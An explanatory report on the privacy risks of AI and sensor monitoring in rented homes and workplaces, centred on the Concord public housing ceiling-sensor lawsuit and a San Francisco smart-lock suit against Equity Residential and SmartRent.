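# Privacy risks of AI surveillance in rented homes and workplaces

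## Who watches whom in rented homes and workplaces

Monitoring is the repeated or continuous recording of a person's behaviour for someone else's use. Landlords monitor tenants and employers monitor workers, and software now does much of the reviewing that caretakers and supervisors once did. *Probation officer on your ceiling* (Gopalakrishnan, 2026) describes a public housing tenant in Concord, New Hampshire, whose landlord tracks conditions in his apartment through a small white box on the living-room ceiling that could pass for a smoke detector. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills and probate, uses software with an OpenAI model to score more than 50 aspects of each call between staff and clients and give managers the results, according to *Co-op Legal Services Uses an OpenAI Model to Score Probate Calls* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

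### The chain: record, judge, alert, keep, pass on, act

Systems like the ceiling box and the call-scoring software follow much the same steps. A device records something, such as a phone call or the sound level in a bedroom. Software then judges the recording, using either a fixed rule (louder than a set level for ten minutes after 11 p.m.) or a trained model that scores the call. Depending on the result, the system may alert someone, such as a property manager by text message. The landlord, the employer or the company that runs the system keeps the recording, often with many others that nobody has looked at, and may pass data on to a contractor, a data broker or a court. Somebody then sends a warning letter, files for eviction or reduces a bonus.

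People who are recorded see least of how their data is shared and acted on. Researchers at three American universities found that some of the most common workplace monitoring programs had shared workers' names and email addresses with hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story. Union representatives in British call centres told Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, that scores for the emotional tone of calls can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40 per cent.

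The two sides of a dispute are often arguing about different steps in surveillance, so it helps to keep the steps apart. Planetizen's *New Hampshire public housing tenants sue over use of monitoring devices* (2026) reports that Concord's housing authority maintains it did not look at the motion data its devices produced. That defence covers judging and acting on the data, but it does not answer a tenant who objects to the recording or to somebody still having it.

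### What AI adds to cameras and time clocks

Cameras and time clocks already recorded a great deal, but employers and landlords lacked the time to go through it. If 20 call-centre agents each take 40 calls a day, a supervisor who listens to eight of those 800 calls hears one per cent of them. Software can process all 800. Pannini and Benassi, who have spent a year surveying and interviewing call-centre workers and their representatives, describe this change from monitoring a sample of calls to monitoring all of them. The worker who spoke about the Co-op system likewise contrasted being monitored on every word with "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes".

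When software scores every call, an agent no longer gets an unfair review because her boss happened to hear her three worst calls of the month. But full coverage removes only errors caused by chance. If the software marks down a regional accent, it does so on every call, and more data will not average out the mistake. Several of the union representatives whom Pannini and Benassi interviewed suspected something like this, though the firms and their suppliers say the software analyses only the technical content of a conversation.

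The Co-op calls its software a support tool that makes no decisions, and rejects the charge that the system is "oppressive and dystopian" (Rose, 2026, *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*). Here again the two sides are addressing somewhat different issues, since the company is talking about who acts on the scores and the worker is talking about the recording.

AI also makes it practical to combine a single record, such as a time-clock entry, with others. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that employers can now build "dossiers" on workers and use them to punish people or try to predict what they will do.

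Plenty of monitoring involves no AI. Checking a noise limit, for example, only requires comparing two numbers. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries, says the same is true of management software in general, and adds that laws written for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, therefore cover only some of it.

### Some terms

A **sensor stream** is a series of readings taken at regular intervals, such as a thermostat's log of the room temperature every five minutes. One sound reading a minute adds up to 1,440 a day and 525,600 a year from one room. An **event** is a single logged change, such as a video doorbell detecting motion at 6:42 p.m. or an office door opening when someone uses a badge.

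An **alert** is a message that software sends to the landlord or employer when it finds that someone has broken a rule or crossed a threshold. A bank's text about an odd card payment is similar, but it goes to the customer whose account is being monitored.

An **inference** is a conclusion about a person that is drawn from recordings but not stated in them. A neighbour who sees the same bedroom light come on at half past four every weekday morning may conclude that someone there works an early shift. Software can reach the same conclusion from sound levels, without using anyone's speech.

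**Biometric data** are measurements of the body or voice that can identify a person, such as the fingerprint that unlocks a phone or the face template (a numerical description of a face) that opens a lobby door. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a worker who must scan their face to log in to a company computer and then stays on camera all day while AI looks for violations.

A **state actor** is a body that must respect constitutional rights because it is part of government or acts for it. City housing authorities are state actors, and so are public school districts when they deal with their teachers.

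### Tenants and workers

Tenants and workers can't easily escape monitoring by moving out or resigning, because they depend on their landlords and employers for housing and income. Their contracts run for months or years, and the monitoring may well begin after they have settled in. A tenant who leaves then loses a deposit, pays for a move and perhaps has to change a child's school, while a worker who resigns goes several weeks without pay. The next landlord or employer may also use the same system.

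Unionised workers can bargain over surveillance, at least in principle. About 38 per cent of American union members surveyed for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reported a contract clause on automated management or surveillance, most commonly one requiring employers to tell workers that the tools are in use. Most tenants sign their leases individually and have no similar protection.

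Negrón thinks that workers with the least power to refuse monitoring tend to be "testing grounds" for its more intrusive kinds. The national figures fit this only in part. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) found that American workers report monitoring at similar rates whatever their pay or education. However, 82 per cent of Black workers and 73 per cent of Hispanic workers reported some monitoring, compared with 65 per cent of White workers, a gap that Hertel-Fernandez attributes to the occupations and industries in which they work. Negrón may still be right about the more intrusive kinds, because a single rate for "any monitoring" counts an office login record the same as a camera over a packing line.

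Employers have a stronger claim to information about their workers than landlords have about their tenants. An employer pays for a worker's time and has some reason to ask how it is spent, even if time is a poor measure of the work. The Associated Press spoke to a pharmacist whose employer timed her appointments and asked why she took so long, though many of her patients needed interpreters. A landlord is owed rent, reasonable care of the property and some peace for the neighbours, but not information about when a tenant sleeps or who comes to dinner. The law reflects this difference. American courts protect the home against government intrusion more strongly than any other place, while a workplace belongs to someone other than the worker. The workday also ends, whereas a sensor on a living-room ceiling runs through the night and picks up children and guests who never signed a lease.

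Remote work can bring workplace surveillance into the home. A union federation told the US government that some employers require remote staff to install software that gives managers access to their computer cameras and microphones, according to *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024). The report is from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress.

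Legal protection also depends on whether the landlord or employer is public or private. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, restrains government but not private parties. The American Civil Liberties Union can therefore liken the sensors in Concord's public housing to continuous warrantless searches, as Bookman (2026) reports in *Concord Housing Authority put high-tech sensors in rentals. Lawsuit claims it's surveillance*. A tenant with the same sensor in a privately owned building would have to rely on the lease and ordinary legislation. Public tenants probably also need the extra legal argument more, since leaving usually means giving up a subsidised rent that is hard to get back.

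### The reasons landlords and employers give

Sensors can help landlords with real problems. Smoke spreads between apartments and reaches neighbours with asthma, and the landlord pays to strip the walls when the smoker moves out. Federal regulations require American public housing authorities to ban indoor smoking. Sensors are also useful for noise disputes, where a tenant who can't sleep otherwise has only their word against the neighbour's. A log of sound levels can settle the matter without storing speech, and it can clear someone whose neighbour complains out of spite. The same devices can detect the damp that leads to mould, which tenants want to know about.

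Landlords also use surveillance for security and to prevent fraud. *Landlord Technologies of Gentrification*, a study by McElroy, Vergerio and Garcia-Salazar that is highly critical of these products, says the systems that spread through New York buildings during the coronavirus pandemic were meant to stop package theft, reduce human contact and keep out anyone not registered with the management. It also profiles a man who founded a company selling software to detect illegal sublets after a subletter allegedly did $67,000 of damage to his apartment. Some tenants like the security. A maker of video intercoms found in its own research that security features attracted renters more than conveniences such as parking did, but the study argues that this reflects the tastes of people who pay higher rents.

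Employers mostly cite output, quality, safety and security as reasons for monitoring. When staff began working from home, managers could no longer see who was working, and a firm that pays for eight hours can fairly ask whether it gets them. Trade associations told the US government that monitoring shows where a worker needs coaching, and a supervisor with that record has less room to favour some workers over others. Employers also want to prevent theft and keep strangers away from sensitive information.

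Safety is employers' strongest reason for monitoring workers. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a follow-up published in September 2025, describes wearable devices that warn assembly-line workers when their heart rate is too high and others that detect dangerous chemicals around oil and gas crews. One union negotiated for hotel housekeepers to carry panic buttons with location tracking because guests sometimes assault them.

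How much each reason matters in practice is less clear. GAO's 2024 report summarised comments from 211 people and organisations. Of these, 76 mentioned productivity, 64 performance, 31 safety and 13 security. But the commenters chose to write in, and 91 were workers while 10 were trade associations, so the counts are better evidence of what the commenters were thinking about than of why employers buy the tools.

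I think the reasons for monitoring are mostly good, but each justifies only the recording it needs. A smoking ban justifies a smoke sensor but not a record of movement around the living room, which the Concord devices also made. Trade association representatives described a version of this problem to GAO, saying that most surveillance tools were designed for safety and security and could do a poor job of measuring productivity.

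### How common it is

There are now some decent figures for workplaces. The best European source is a survey of 70,316 people across all EU member states in 2024 and 2025. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the main results in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), and Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* gives the sample size. For the United States, Hertel-Fernandez used a July 2024 survey of 1,273 workers by the polling firm YouGov. For call recording, the source is a November 2025 survey by Pannini and Benassi of more than 700 workers.

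| Kind of monitoring | Share who report it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging of working hours | 37% of EU workers | Joint Research Centre |
| Track cards for entry, exit or movement | 36% of EU workers | Joint Research Centre |
| Cameras | 14% of EU workers | Joint Research Centre |
| Productivity tracking | 36.8% of US workers | Hertel-Fernandez |
| Location tracking | 26.6% of US workers | Hertel-Fernandez |
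| Monitoring of work phones, tablets or computers | 52.1% of US workers who regularly use one | Hertel-Fernandez |
| Constant voice recording | 81.3% of surveyed agents in UK telecoms and finance call centres | Pannini and Benassi |

These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because they are based on what workers believe. Employers often have no duty to disclose their tools, so some workers will miss monitoring that exists and others will report monitoring that doesn't, as Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges. The wording of the questions probably matters as well. In the American survey, 44.6 per cent reported cameras, three times the European share. Different laws may explain some of that gap, but a shop assistant who works under a security camera could reasonably answer yes to one version of the question and no to another. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), who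 work with the European data, complain that most EU-level sources cover too few kinds of monitoring.

Surveys of employers give much higher figures. The OECD asked more than 6,000 managers in six countries and found monitoring tools in about 90 per cent of American firms, 67 per cent in four European countries and 32 per cent in Japan. This doesn't contradict the workers' answers, because a firm counts if it has just one such tool, such as software that records working time. The OECD says its broad definition raises the overall rates. By contrast, *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, found that only 17 per cent of workers say a computer programme monitors their performance to a large or some extent.

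Many of the published figures come from companies with something to sell. ExpressVPN, which sells software that hides internet traffic from onlookers, reports in its *U.S. survey* that over 73 per cent of companies use online monitoring tools. That figure is plausible next to the OECD's, but outsiders often can't check how such surveys found their respondents or what they asked. Hertel-Fernandez cites the lack of transparent methods in private-sector research as one reason for running a new survey.

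The evidence for rented homes is far thinner, and there seems to be no representative survey of tenants. McElroy and colleagues found 498 New York apartments advertising a "virtual doorman" on the listings site Craigslist in April 2021, 385 of them in Brooklyn, and they warn that this is a small fraction of the addresses with such technology. They also give company totals, such as more than 5,000 properties worldwide for one intercom maker. Both counts are about five years old and cover only technology at the front door. Landlords advertise virtual doormen because they expect renters to want them, and they are less likely to mention a sensor on the bedroom ceiling.

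## Ceiling sensors in one city's public housing, from installation to lawsuit

In Concord, everything from recording to eviction notice happened in one landlord's buildings, and the landlord's own files document most of it. Two tenants, Mark LaValley and Terri King, sued their landlord, the Concord Housing and Redevelopment Authority, on 2 September 2026 over the sensors on the ceilings of about 300 subsidised apartments. Their lawyers, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its New Hampshire branch and New Hampshire Legal Assistance, filed the case in Merrimack County Superior Court, according to the ACLU's *LaValley v. Concord Housing and Redevelopment Authority*.

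No court has ruled on the facts, and the fullest account of them is the ACLU of New Hampshire's *Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, which is written to argue the tenants' case. Anything in it about what tenants understood, or why officials acted as they did, is an allegation. The totals of readings and events below are better supported. The tenants' lawyers counted them from records they obtained in May 2026 under New Hampshire's right-to-know law, which lets people request records from public bodies. Those records include every reading available in the authority's account with the sensor company.

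### Buying a "smoking detector"

On 2 May 2024, the authority's board agreed to pay $46,060 for 329 monitors from Minut, a Swedish company that sells mainly to owners of short-term rentals. The price was $50 a sensor, plus $7.50 a month each for the first year's service. The board's chair told her colleagues that the authority needed a clear written policy before staff installed anything. The board's minutes are among the exhibits appended to the ACLU's *Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

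Julie Palmeri, the authority's executive director, wanted evidence against tenants who smoked indoors or kept their neighbours awake. Later that month she emailed property managers at a local homelessness charity to recommend the devices. She called them "smoking detectors" and argued that they were expensive but cost far less than getting a smoked-in apartment ready for the next tenant. She didn't mention that they could also sense motion. Staff seem to have thought of the monitor as a detector for cigarette smoke and loud parties. But the manual the authority received lists motion among the sensors and advises owners to mount the device where people often walk, such as a hallway.

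The system cost more than the board had been told. Palmeri put the service at about $22,000 a year after the first year, but 329 monitors at $7.50 a month come to $29,610 a year. By August 2024 the internet provider had upgraded the connection three times and the authority's internet bills had quadrupled. Concrete walls in the two largest buildings then interfered with the signal, and staff had to set up another network. The first monitors were running by 21 October 2024, and the last building got its monitors in mid-January 2026. By 22 June 2026 about 299 homes had a monitor, according to the authority's records.

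Staff put monitors in every apartment regardless of the tenant's history, though they sometimes started with tenants they suspected of smoking. In one text message, Tom Buckman, the director of special projects, said he had installed a monitor because the apartment "smelled like pot" and people kept complaining. The tenants' lawyers take such messages as proof that staff could already find smokers by smell. According to the public radio station WSHU (2026), the authority responds that the devices detect violations more accurately. That could well be true where a caretaker has to guess which of a dozen doors in a corridor the smoke comes from, but it would justify sensors only in apartments near the smell, not in all of the nearly 300 where the authority put them.

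### What the box records

The monitor sits on a magnetic plate fixed to the ceiling. One sensor measures volatile organic compounds, vapours that the company uses to tell cigarette and marijuana smoke from cooking. Others measure temperature, humidity and sound about once a minute. The sound reading is a single number in decibels, so the device stores no speech. Another sensor detects when somebody removes the monitor from its plate.

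Motion sensing works differently. A passive infrared sensor, the kind in many security lights, responds to the heat of a moving body. The landlords' app normally shows hourly totals, but the system logs the exact second movement begins and then a new event for every 45 seconds it continues. In some apartments the monitor logged more than 1,300 events in one day. If each stands for 45 seconds, that is more than 16 hours of movement.

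The monitor can also estimate how many people are in a home by counting their devices. In an example on a Minut help page, which is in the complaint's appendix, the software multiplies an apartment's capacity of four guests by a "crowd multiplier" of 2.4 and by 1.5 devices per person, and sends an alert at 15 devices, or roughly ten people. The page describes Wi-Fi signals, while the tenants' lawyers believe that the monitors look for Bluetooth signals from Apple products. The authority says it doesn't use the device-counting feature. Its files contain more than 2.5 million Bluetooth scans from 198 apartments, typically one every half hour, but no counts of devices. The sensor was evidently working, but there is no evidence that anybody at the authority learned how many guests a tenant had.

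The housing authority sees only part of what the device collects. Its app shows motion events, sound, temperature and humidity. Only Minut receives the readings for ambient light, airborne particles, carbon monoxide and organic compounds. The authority learns whether smoke was detected but doesn't receive the measurements used to detect it.

The authority released 213,026 files totaling 74 gigabytes. They include over 134 million sound readings and over 19 million motion events from October 2024 to June 2026. Across 299 homes, the sound readings average about 448,000 per home, enough for one reading every minute for 311 days.

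### Reading one tenant's day

LaValley lives alone in a one-bedroom apartment with the monitor in his living room. It logged 64,944 motion events from 15 November 2025, when he moved in, to 9 June 2026, or about 315 a day. Each event lasts up to 45 seconds, so they add up to at most a little under four hours of movement near the sensor each day.

His lawyers plotted the average week. Movement is rarest between midnight and noon, builds through the afternoon, peaks at about six in the evening and nearly stops by midnight. Sound follows a similar curve but starts to rise at about eight in the morning. From the two records together, it looks more likely that he is up by mid-morning and either in another room or sitting still, whereas motion alone might suggest that he sleeps until noon.

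Estimating when LaValley woke on a particular day mostly requires looking for a sudden rise in the noise readings. Suppose, with invented figures, that the living room stays between 36 and 38 decibels from one in the morning, then jumps from 37 at 7:12 to 58 at 7:13 and stays above the night's level for the next hour. An alarm clock or a running tap would produce that pattern. Since there is a reading every minute, the estimate can't be off by much if the noise was LaValley getting up. A short program could repeat the search for all 206 mornings, then separate weekdays from weekends and pick out the days when he got up late. Days with no jump in noise are probably days when he was away.

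The complaint includes no check of these inferences against a diary or LaValley's memory, so their error rate is unknown. Traffic, a neighbour's radio or a noisy radiator could also raise the sound level at seven. LaValley lives alone, so nearly everything the monitor picks up comes from him. In a home with two people, the device cannot tell which of them got up.

Night-time activity stands out because nights are usually still. In another tenant's apartment, the monitor typically logged no movement between 1 and 8 a.m., but on one Tuesday in late September both sound and motion rose sharply between 2:57 and 3:15 a.m. The lawyers suggest that the tenant would consider whatever happened highly private, though it might equally have been a sick child or a blocked toilet. A landlord couldn't tell which from the log, and finding out would mean asking the tenant to explain what she was doing in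 her own home at that hour.

Terri King lives with her husband Gary, who has terminal heart failure and dementia. Staff put their monitor on the ceiling of the inner hallway that connects their rooms. One night in May 2026, it logged 13 motion events in five clusters between 1 and 5 a.m. To anyone who knew about Gary's illness, that would look like a bad night for both of them.

In *Know they're OK, without knocking on every door*, the company Minut offers operators of senior housing a ceiling sensor that sends an alert when it detects no motion for a set time, in place of staff rounds. Residents who live alone and fear a fall may welcome this. But if motion events can show whether a resident is all right, it is hard to argue that they disclose nothing personal.

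### From a reading to a lease violation

The software applies a fixed rule to noise. If the level stays for ten minutes above a threshold set by the landlord, the app sends an alert. At 3:06 a.m. on 16 January 2026, Palmeri received an email headed "It's been noisy for 10 minutes", which listed one living room at 83 decibels against a threshold of 80. Ten minutes later, a second email reported that the apartment was quiet and included a button for creating an incident report to support a noise complaint.

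The threshold moved around. The lawyers reconstructed its history from the alerts in the authority's files:

| Period | Threshold for a noise alert |
|---|---|
| 21 October to 10 December 2024 | 75 decibels |
| 14 December 2024 to 7 September 2025 | 80 decibels |
| After 7 September 2025 | 80 in some apartments, 90 in others |
| Late April 2026 | 80 in some apartments, 83 in others |
| Late May 2026 | 85 in some apartments |

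One apartment's threshold changed at least seven times in one month, moving back and forth between 80 and 90 decibels. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a sound at 90 has about 32 times the power of one at 75. Minut's guide lists a small gathering with raised voices at 70 to 75 decibels, and the tenants' lawyers cite vacuum cleaners and hairdryers at about 80. The ten-minute requirement excludes a ringing telephone, but not the noise of someone cleaning the whole apartment.

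There could be an innocent explanation. A careful manager who kept getting alerts about vacuum cleaners would raise the threshold until the alerts matched real disturbances, and might do so one apartment at a time. Even so, none of the authority's notices disclosed the threshold, and the tenants didn't know that it existed or that a neighbour's might be higher.

The monitor also measures noise in the wrong place. A lease protects the neighbours' quiet, but the monitor measures the sound level in the room where the noise starts. How much of it reaches the neighbours depends on the building, and concrete thick enough to disrupt the Wi-Fi presumably muffles much of the music too. Without a complaint from a neighbour, as the ACLU of New Hampshire argues, a high reading doesn't show that anyone was disturbed.

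Smoke alerts depend on a trained model, and Minut is more cautious about its accuracy than the authority is. In its terms of service, Minut says that it uses machine learning to detect events such as cigarette smoke, that such models are "probabilistic systems", and that results "may occasionally be inaccurate or incomplete". Customers must judge for themselves whether a result is accurate. The authority told tenants in its notice, without qualification, that the monitor does not report smoke from burning food or candles. The lawyers printed Minut's terms from its website in June 2026, so the wording may have been different when the authority signed up two years earlier.

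An error would be hard for anyone in Concord to catch. Only Minut holds the air readings, so the authority can't check an alert against them, and a tenant who insists she was frying onions has no evidence to support her. Where few tenants smoke indoors, even an accurate detector can produce a fair number of false alerts. Neither the company nor the authority has given an error rate for these apartments.

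The authority's notice explained what would happen after an alert. A first report of smoking would lead to a written warning, and repeat offences to an eviction action. Noise would lead to a letter, then a "pre-eviction meeting", then eviction proceedings if the tenant missed the meeting and the noise continued. Tenants could request an informal grievance hearing. Staff had issued the first violation notice based on monitor data by 14 December 2024, less than two months after the first devices began operating.

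### What tenants learned about motion

Tenants generally received two notices, although not everyone got both. In the first, the authority gave the date on which staff would come to install "the Minut Monitors", "whether you are home or not", but didn't explain what a Minut Monitor was. In the second, headed "Minut Monitoring System", it described sensors for smoking, excessive noise and temperature, and assured tenants that the device had no camera and did not record sound or listen to them. It did not mention the motion and Bluetooth sensors.

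In January 2026, a tenant at Parmenter Place, the last building on the list, emailed the property manager to ask whether the device would monitor motion. The manager replied that it was for smoke and noise and recorded no audio or video. When the tenant pointed out that these monitors come with infrared motion sensors, the manager sent an attachment "to clarify that the system does not monitor motion". The tenant answered with a screenshot from an internet search.

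At that point Palmeri asked Minut, "Minut monitors don't track motion do they?" Instead of answering directly, the company's representative explained that Minut could switch on security alarms based on motion, and that nobody had configured this for Concord. Palmeri forwarded his reply to the tenant. By then the monitors had logged more than 12 million motion events in 270 apartments, an average of 44,628 per apartment.

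This exchange probably helps the authority on the question of intent, since a director who had been studying tenants' movements would hardly have needed to ask whether the devices recorded them. But it seriously weakens the claim that tenants had fair notice, because a tenant asked the right question in writing and got the wrong answer. The first official mention of the motion sensor that the lawyers know of came seven months later, in August 2026, when the authority posted a sheet in one building's common area to calm fears about radiation. The sheet included a passing remark that the motion sensor detects body heat.

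### Signing, refusing and removing

The authority started installing monitors before it had a lease addendum to cover them. Staff were still drafting one in July 2025, when the monitors in the first buildings had probably taken tens of millions of sound readings. The addendum repeated the text of the notice, required at least one monitor in each apartment and made any breach of its conditions grounds for ending the lease. Tenants signed it for their whole tenancy. The addendum set a $30 charge for putting back a monitor that somebody had removed and a $300 charge for a damaged one, six times the price the board had approved.

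LaValley had been through a period of unstable housing and had spent almost a year on the waiting list when an apartment came up. On 12 November 2025 the property manager told him briefly that the monitor was for noise and smoke, and he signed the addendum with the rest of the lease papers. He thought it was a formality, but he also understood that he might lose the apartment if he refused. When he moved in three days later, the monitor was already running. He has since had to let staff in to charge its battery, which they need to do about twice a year.

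The first tenant to object formally did so in the summer of 2025. A senior staff member wrote in a text message that the tenant "can move with 30-day notice" if they did not want the monitor. In late August the authority went to district court, alleging that the tenant would not let staff in to reinstall the device. The tenant's lawyers argued that the installation violated the state constitution, and on 5 November the authority withdrew the case, which covered only that household. Two days later Buckman reported that every monitor in the Kennedy Building was active.

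When staff came to install the monitor in King's apartment in mid-January 2026, she objected bluntly, and Buckman replied that they had to do it. King says her husband took the monitor off its plate once that month. On 4 March the authority, citing its automated reports, accused the couple of tampering with the monitor nine times in February and of leaving it outdoors. It fined them $50 for each instance of tampering, $450 in all, for breaking an addendum they had not signed. Under that addendum, reinstalling the monitor nine times would have cost them only $270.

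Two days later, the authority added a $15 late fee and sent a "Final Warning Regarding Tenancy" that called the monitor "a required fixture of your unit". It then added a second late fee, and on 2 April it served the Kings with an eviction notice and a demand for rent that included the fines. New Hampshire Legal Assistance took up the case. In May the lawyers on both sides confirmed that there was no signed addendum, and the authority waived the charges and dropped the eviction.

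So nobody tested the tampering reports, which may have been accurate. From 17 January to 9 June the Kings' monitor produced more than 199,000 sound readings, about 97 per cent of the number expected from an uninterrupted device. If the monitor was removed, either the removals were short or it kept recording. The complaint mentions connection problems with the device, but it isn't clear from the complaint whether these could have caused false reports.

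The two sides in the Kings' case disagree about how many tenants signed the addendum. In January 2026 the authority's lawyer wrote that all tenants except one had signed, and that going through more than 300 files to produce the signatures would be unduly burdensome. The tenants' lawyers believe that many have not signed. One property manager planned to include the addendum with the paperwork for renewing tenants' subsidies, some of which is due only every three years. If other managers did the same, signatures would have kept arriving long after the monitors were running.

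### Who keeps the readings

According to the complaint, the board's chair asked in May 2024 for a policy that would cover how long to keep the data. The authority had not drafted a retention policy by January 2026, and the tenants' lawyers believe it still had none in July. In practice, that leaves the decision to Minut, which stores the readings on servers in the European Union.

Minut's privacy policy sets no fixed retention period. The company keeps personal data for as long as it considers necessary and reserves the right to delete it after two years of inactivity. That would mean inactivity by the account holder, which in Concord is the landlord, so a tenant's readings can stay after she moves out for as long as the authority remains a customer. Minut may keep anonymised data indefinitely. The files released in 2026 went back to the staff training session of June 2024 and covered apartments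 from which the authority had since removed the monitor.

The company acknowledges in its privacy policy that sensor data combined with other data may reveal information about people's "location, activities or habits", and the guide released with the files advises readers to treat them as sensitive personal data. The files list apartment numbers instead of names, but a landlord knows who lives in each apartment.

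The authority refused one tenant's written request for the data from her own monitor, but the lawyers obtained readings from nearly 300 homes through a records request. The ACLU of New Hampshire warns that an abusive former partner could use such data to learn a victim's routine, and the complaint argues that anyone who knows the address might be able to request it. The authority could perhaps refuse a stranger on privacy grounds, but it appears to have no policy on who may see the data, so the decision would fall to whichever employee handled the request.

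### The authority's reply

Palmeri rejected the accusation of surveillance in a statement that the Concord Monitor printed the day after the tenants sued. She wrote that the authority uses the sensors only for health, safety and compliance with the rules on its property, and that the main purpose is to enforce the federal smoking ban. She said the devices do not record sound, voice or motion and "only register" whether noise stays above a set level for ten minutes. She added that the ACLU knew the authority had never collected or stored voice, continuous audio or invasive personal data.

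She is right about voice, and the tenants don't claim otherwise. The rest of what she said doesn't match the files her own agency released. She described when the noise sensor sends an alert but left out the reading it stores every minute. The authority's records also contain 19 million motion events. She may have meant that Minut, not the authority, stores the data. That would be true of the servers, but staff can open the readings in their app at any time. Gopalakrishnan reported in October that the authority was still denying that the sensors track motion, although court records showed that they do.

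The narrower defence that Planetizen reported, that the authority never looked at the motion data, is easier to believe. Palmeri's question to Minut supports it, and no warning or fine described in the complaint relies on a tenant's movements. If this is true, the authority recorded when its tenants moved about their homes for nearly two years and had no use for the data. That may be easier to excuse than spying, but the lack of any purpose is also the strongest argument for switching the motion sensor off.

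### The lawsuit and the settlement talks

The tenants ask the court to declare the monitoring unconstitutional, stop it, bar fines and evictions based on it, and order the authority to delete the data. They seek no money apart from legal fees. Minut is not a defendant, so the authority would have to ask the company to delete its copies. Both claims rest on the New Hampshire constitution. One invokes its ban on unreasonable searches, and the other invokes Article 2-b, a 2018 amendment that protects "private or personal information" from government intrusion and so doesn't require the tenants to show that a search took place.

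LaValley and King want to represent everyone in the same position, around 500 people according to the complaint. Their motion for a class action (ACLU, 2026) covers all current and future tenants who have or will have a monitor. The case deliberately includes one plaintiff who signed the addendum and one who didn't, so that the authority can't defeat it by pointing to signatures. A class action would also make it harder for the authority to end the dispute as it did in 2025, when it gave up against the one tenant who had a lawyer.

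Gopalakrishnan (2026) reported in *Lawsuit over surveillance devices in Concord public housing enters settlement talks* that the case was on hold as of 17 November 2026 while the two sides pursued a settlement. A deal could get the monitors removed, or at least the motion sensors switched off, well before a trial would. But like the withdrawn case, it would leave the constitutional question unanswered for other tenants.

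## What locks, cameras, software and headsets record

The ceiling sensors in Concord logged movement but could not identify who was moving. A smart lock records much less of what happens inside an apartment, but it records a name with each entry.

### Smart locks and thermostats

On 4 December 2025 three current and former tenants and the San Francisco Tenants Union sued Equity Residential, a private landlord with more than 30,000 apartments in California. They also sued SmartRent, which supplies Equity's "smart home" systems. Equity began installing the systems in California in about 2023, and by 2024 it had put smart locks, thermostats and leak sensors in 70 per cent of its buildings, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*.

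Tenants open the lock with a phone app, a digital key on a phone or watch, or a code. A small hub in the apartment passes the lock's data to SmartRent over the internet. When one of the tenants, Adrian Phua, unlocked his door on about 7 May 2025, a technical analysis for the lawsuit captured the message that went out, which contained his full name and the time. The lock sends a similar message when someone locks the door, even by hand. The other devices work in much the same way:

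| Device | What it sends | What else that could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Who unlocked the door and when, and each time someone locks it | Working hours, nights away |
| Guest code | The same, for a friend or house sitter with their own code | How often someone visits or stays over |
| Thermostat | Temperature, humidity, settings and fan status, even when idle | Bedtimes, holidays, a need for extra warmth |
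| Leak sensor | Whether it detects water | Little by itself, but an alert brings staff in to inspect |

Phua had all of these devices, while the other two plaintiffs had only a lock and a hub.

The lock's log is much smaller than Concord's files. A household that locks and unlocks its door four times a day produces 2,920 entries a year, which a manager could read in an afternoon without any software. If a tenant gives her boyfriend a guest code, the log might show him letting himself in at about seven on Friday evening, and then nothing until somebody locks the door at eight the next morning. He probably stayed the night. Many leases limit how often a guest may stay overnight, so a lock that Equity describes as a security feature could also supply evidence against her.

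The log can also be misleading. It shows whose code was used, so if the boyfriend lends his code to his brother, the entry lists the boyfriend. When five people walk in together, the log has only one entry.

It is less certain how much of this Equity's staff see. The tenants' lawyers say that Equity gives tenants control of the lock and thermostat but keeps access to the data. They rely largely on SmartRent's general statements to landlords, such as that its data show when people are in a unit and how residents use their devices. SmartRent's list includes motion data, but the lawyers describe no motion sensors in these three apartments, so any record of who was home would have to come from the locks and thermostats.

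In June 2025 SmartRent announced SMRT IQ, an AI assistant that answers a landlord's typed questions from live device data, down to a single apartment. The company suggests asking which units use over 50 per cent more heating and cooling than the community average. The answer would help a manager find a broken heater, but it would also identify a tenant who keeps her apartment hot because she is ill. The lawyers believe that Equity has this tool or soon will, but they haven't shown that anyone there has used it. They also point out that SmartRent took part in a 2025 conference panel on using residents' activity to predict whether they will renew their leases, which has little to do with maintenance or access.

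Tenants can see their own log only through SmartRent's phone app, which also collects data. Exodus, a French nonprofit that examines Android apps, found that the app requests nine permissions that Android classes as dangerous, including precise location, the camera and audio recording. Requesting a permission doesn't prove that the app uses it. Older versions of Android required location access before an app could look for nearby Bluetooth devices, which may explain the location request, but the reason for requesting audio recording is less clear.

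Phua also asked SmartRent for his data under California's consumer privacy law. The company sent him his name, phone number, email address, street address and the IP address he last signed in from. It sent no lock or thermostat records, although the activity feed in his app listed changes to his thermostat.

The lock is only one of several systems in Equity's buildings that record residents. In some buildings tenants use Brivo, another company's app, for the lifts and common areas, and electronic parcel lockers log when tenants collect deliveries. SmartRent advertises that its system can connect with Brivo and nearly two dozen other products. A landlord who combined these records could follow a tenant from the lift to the apartment door and see roughly when she went out again.

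### Equity's answer

Equity denies that it has infringed anyone's privacy. In Equity Residential's *Equity Defendants’ Motion to Compel Arbitration & Stay Proceedings* (2026), its lawyers say that the technology lowers residents' bills, prevents safety and maintenance problems and cuts the buildings' carbon emissions. A leak sensor under a sink can prevent water damage to the flat below, and a tenant at work can let in a plumber without hiding a key. These benefits are real, but none of them requires the landlord to have a log of named entries. SmartRent could show the log to the tenant alone and tell Equity only that a lock's battery is low.

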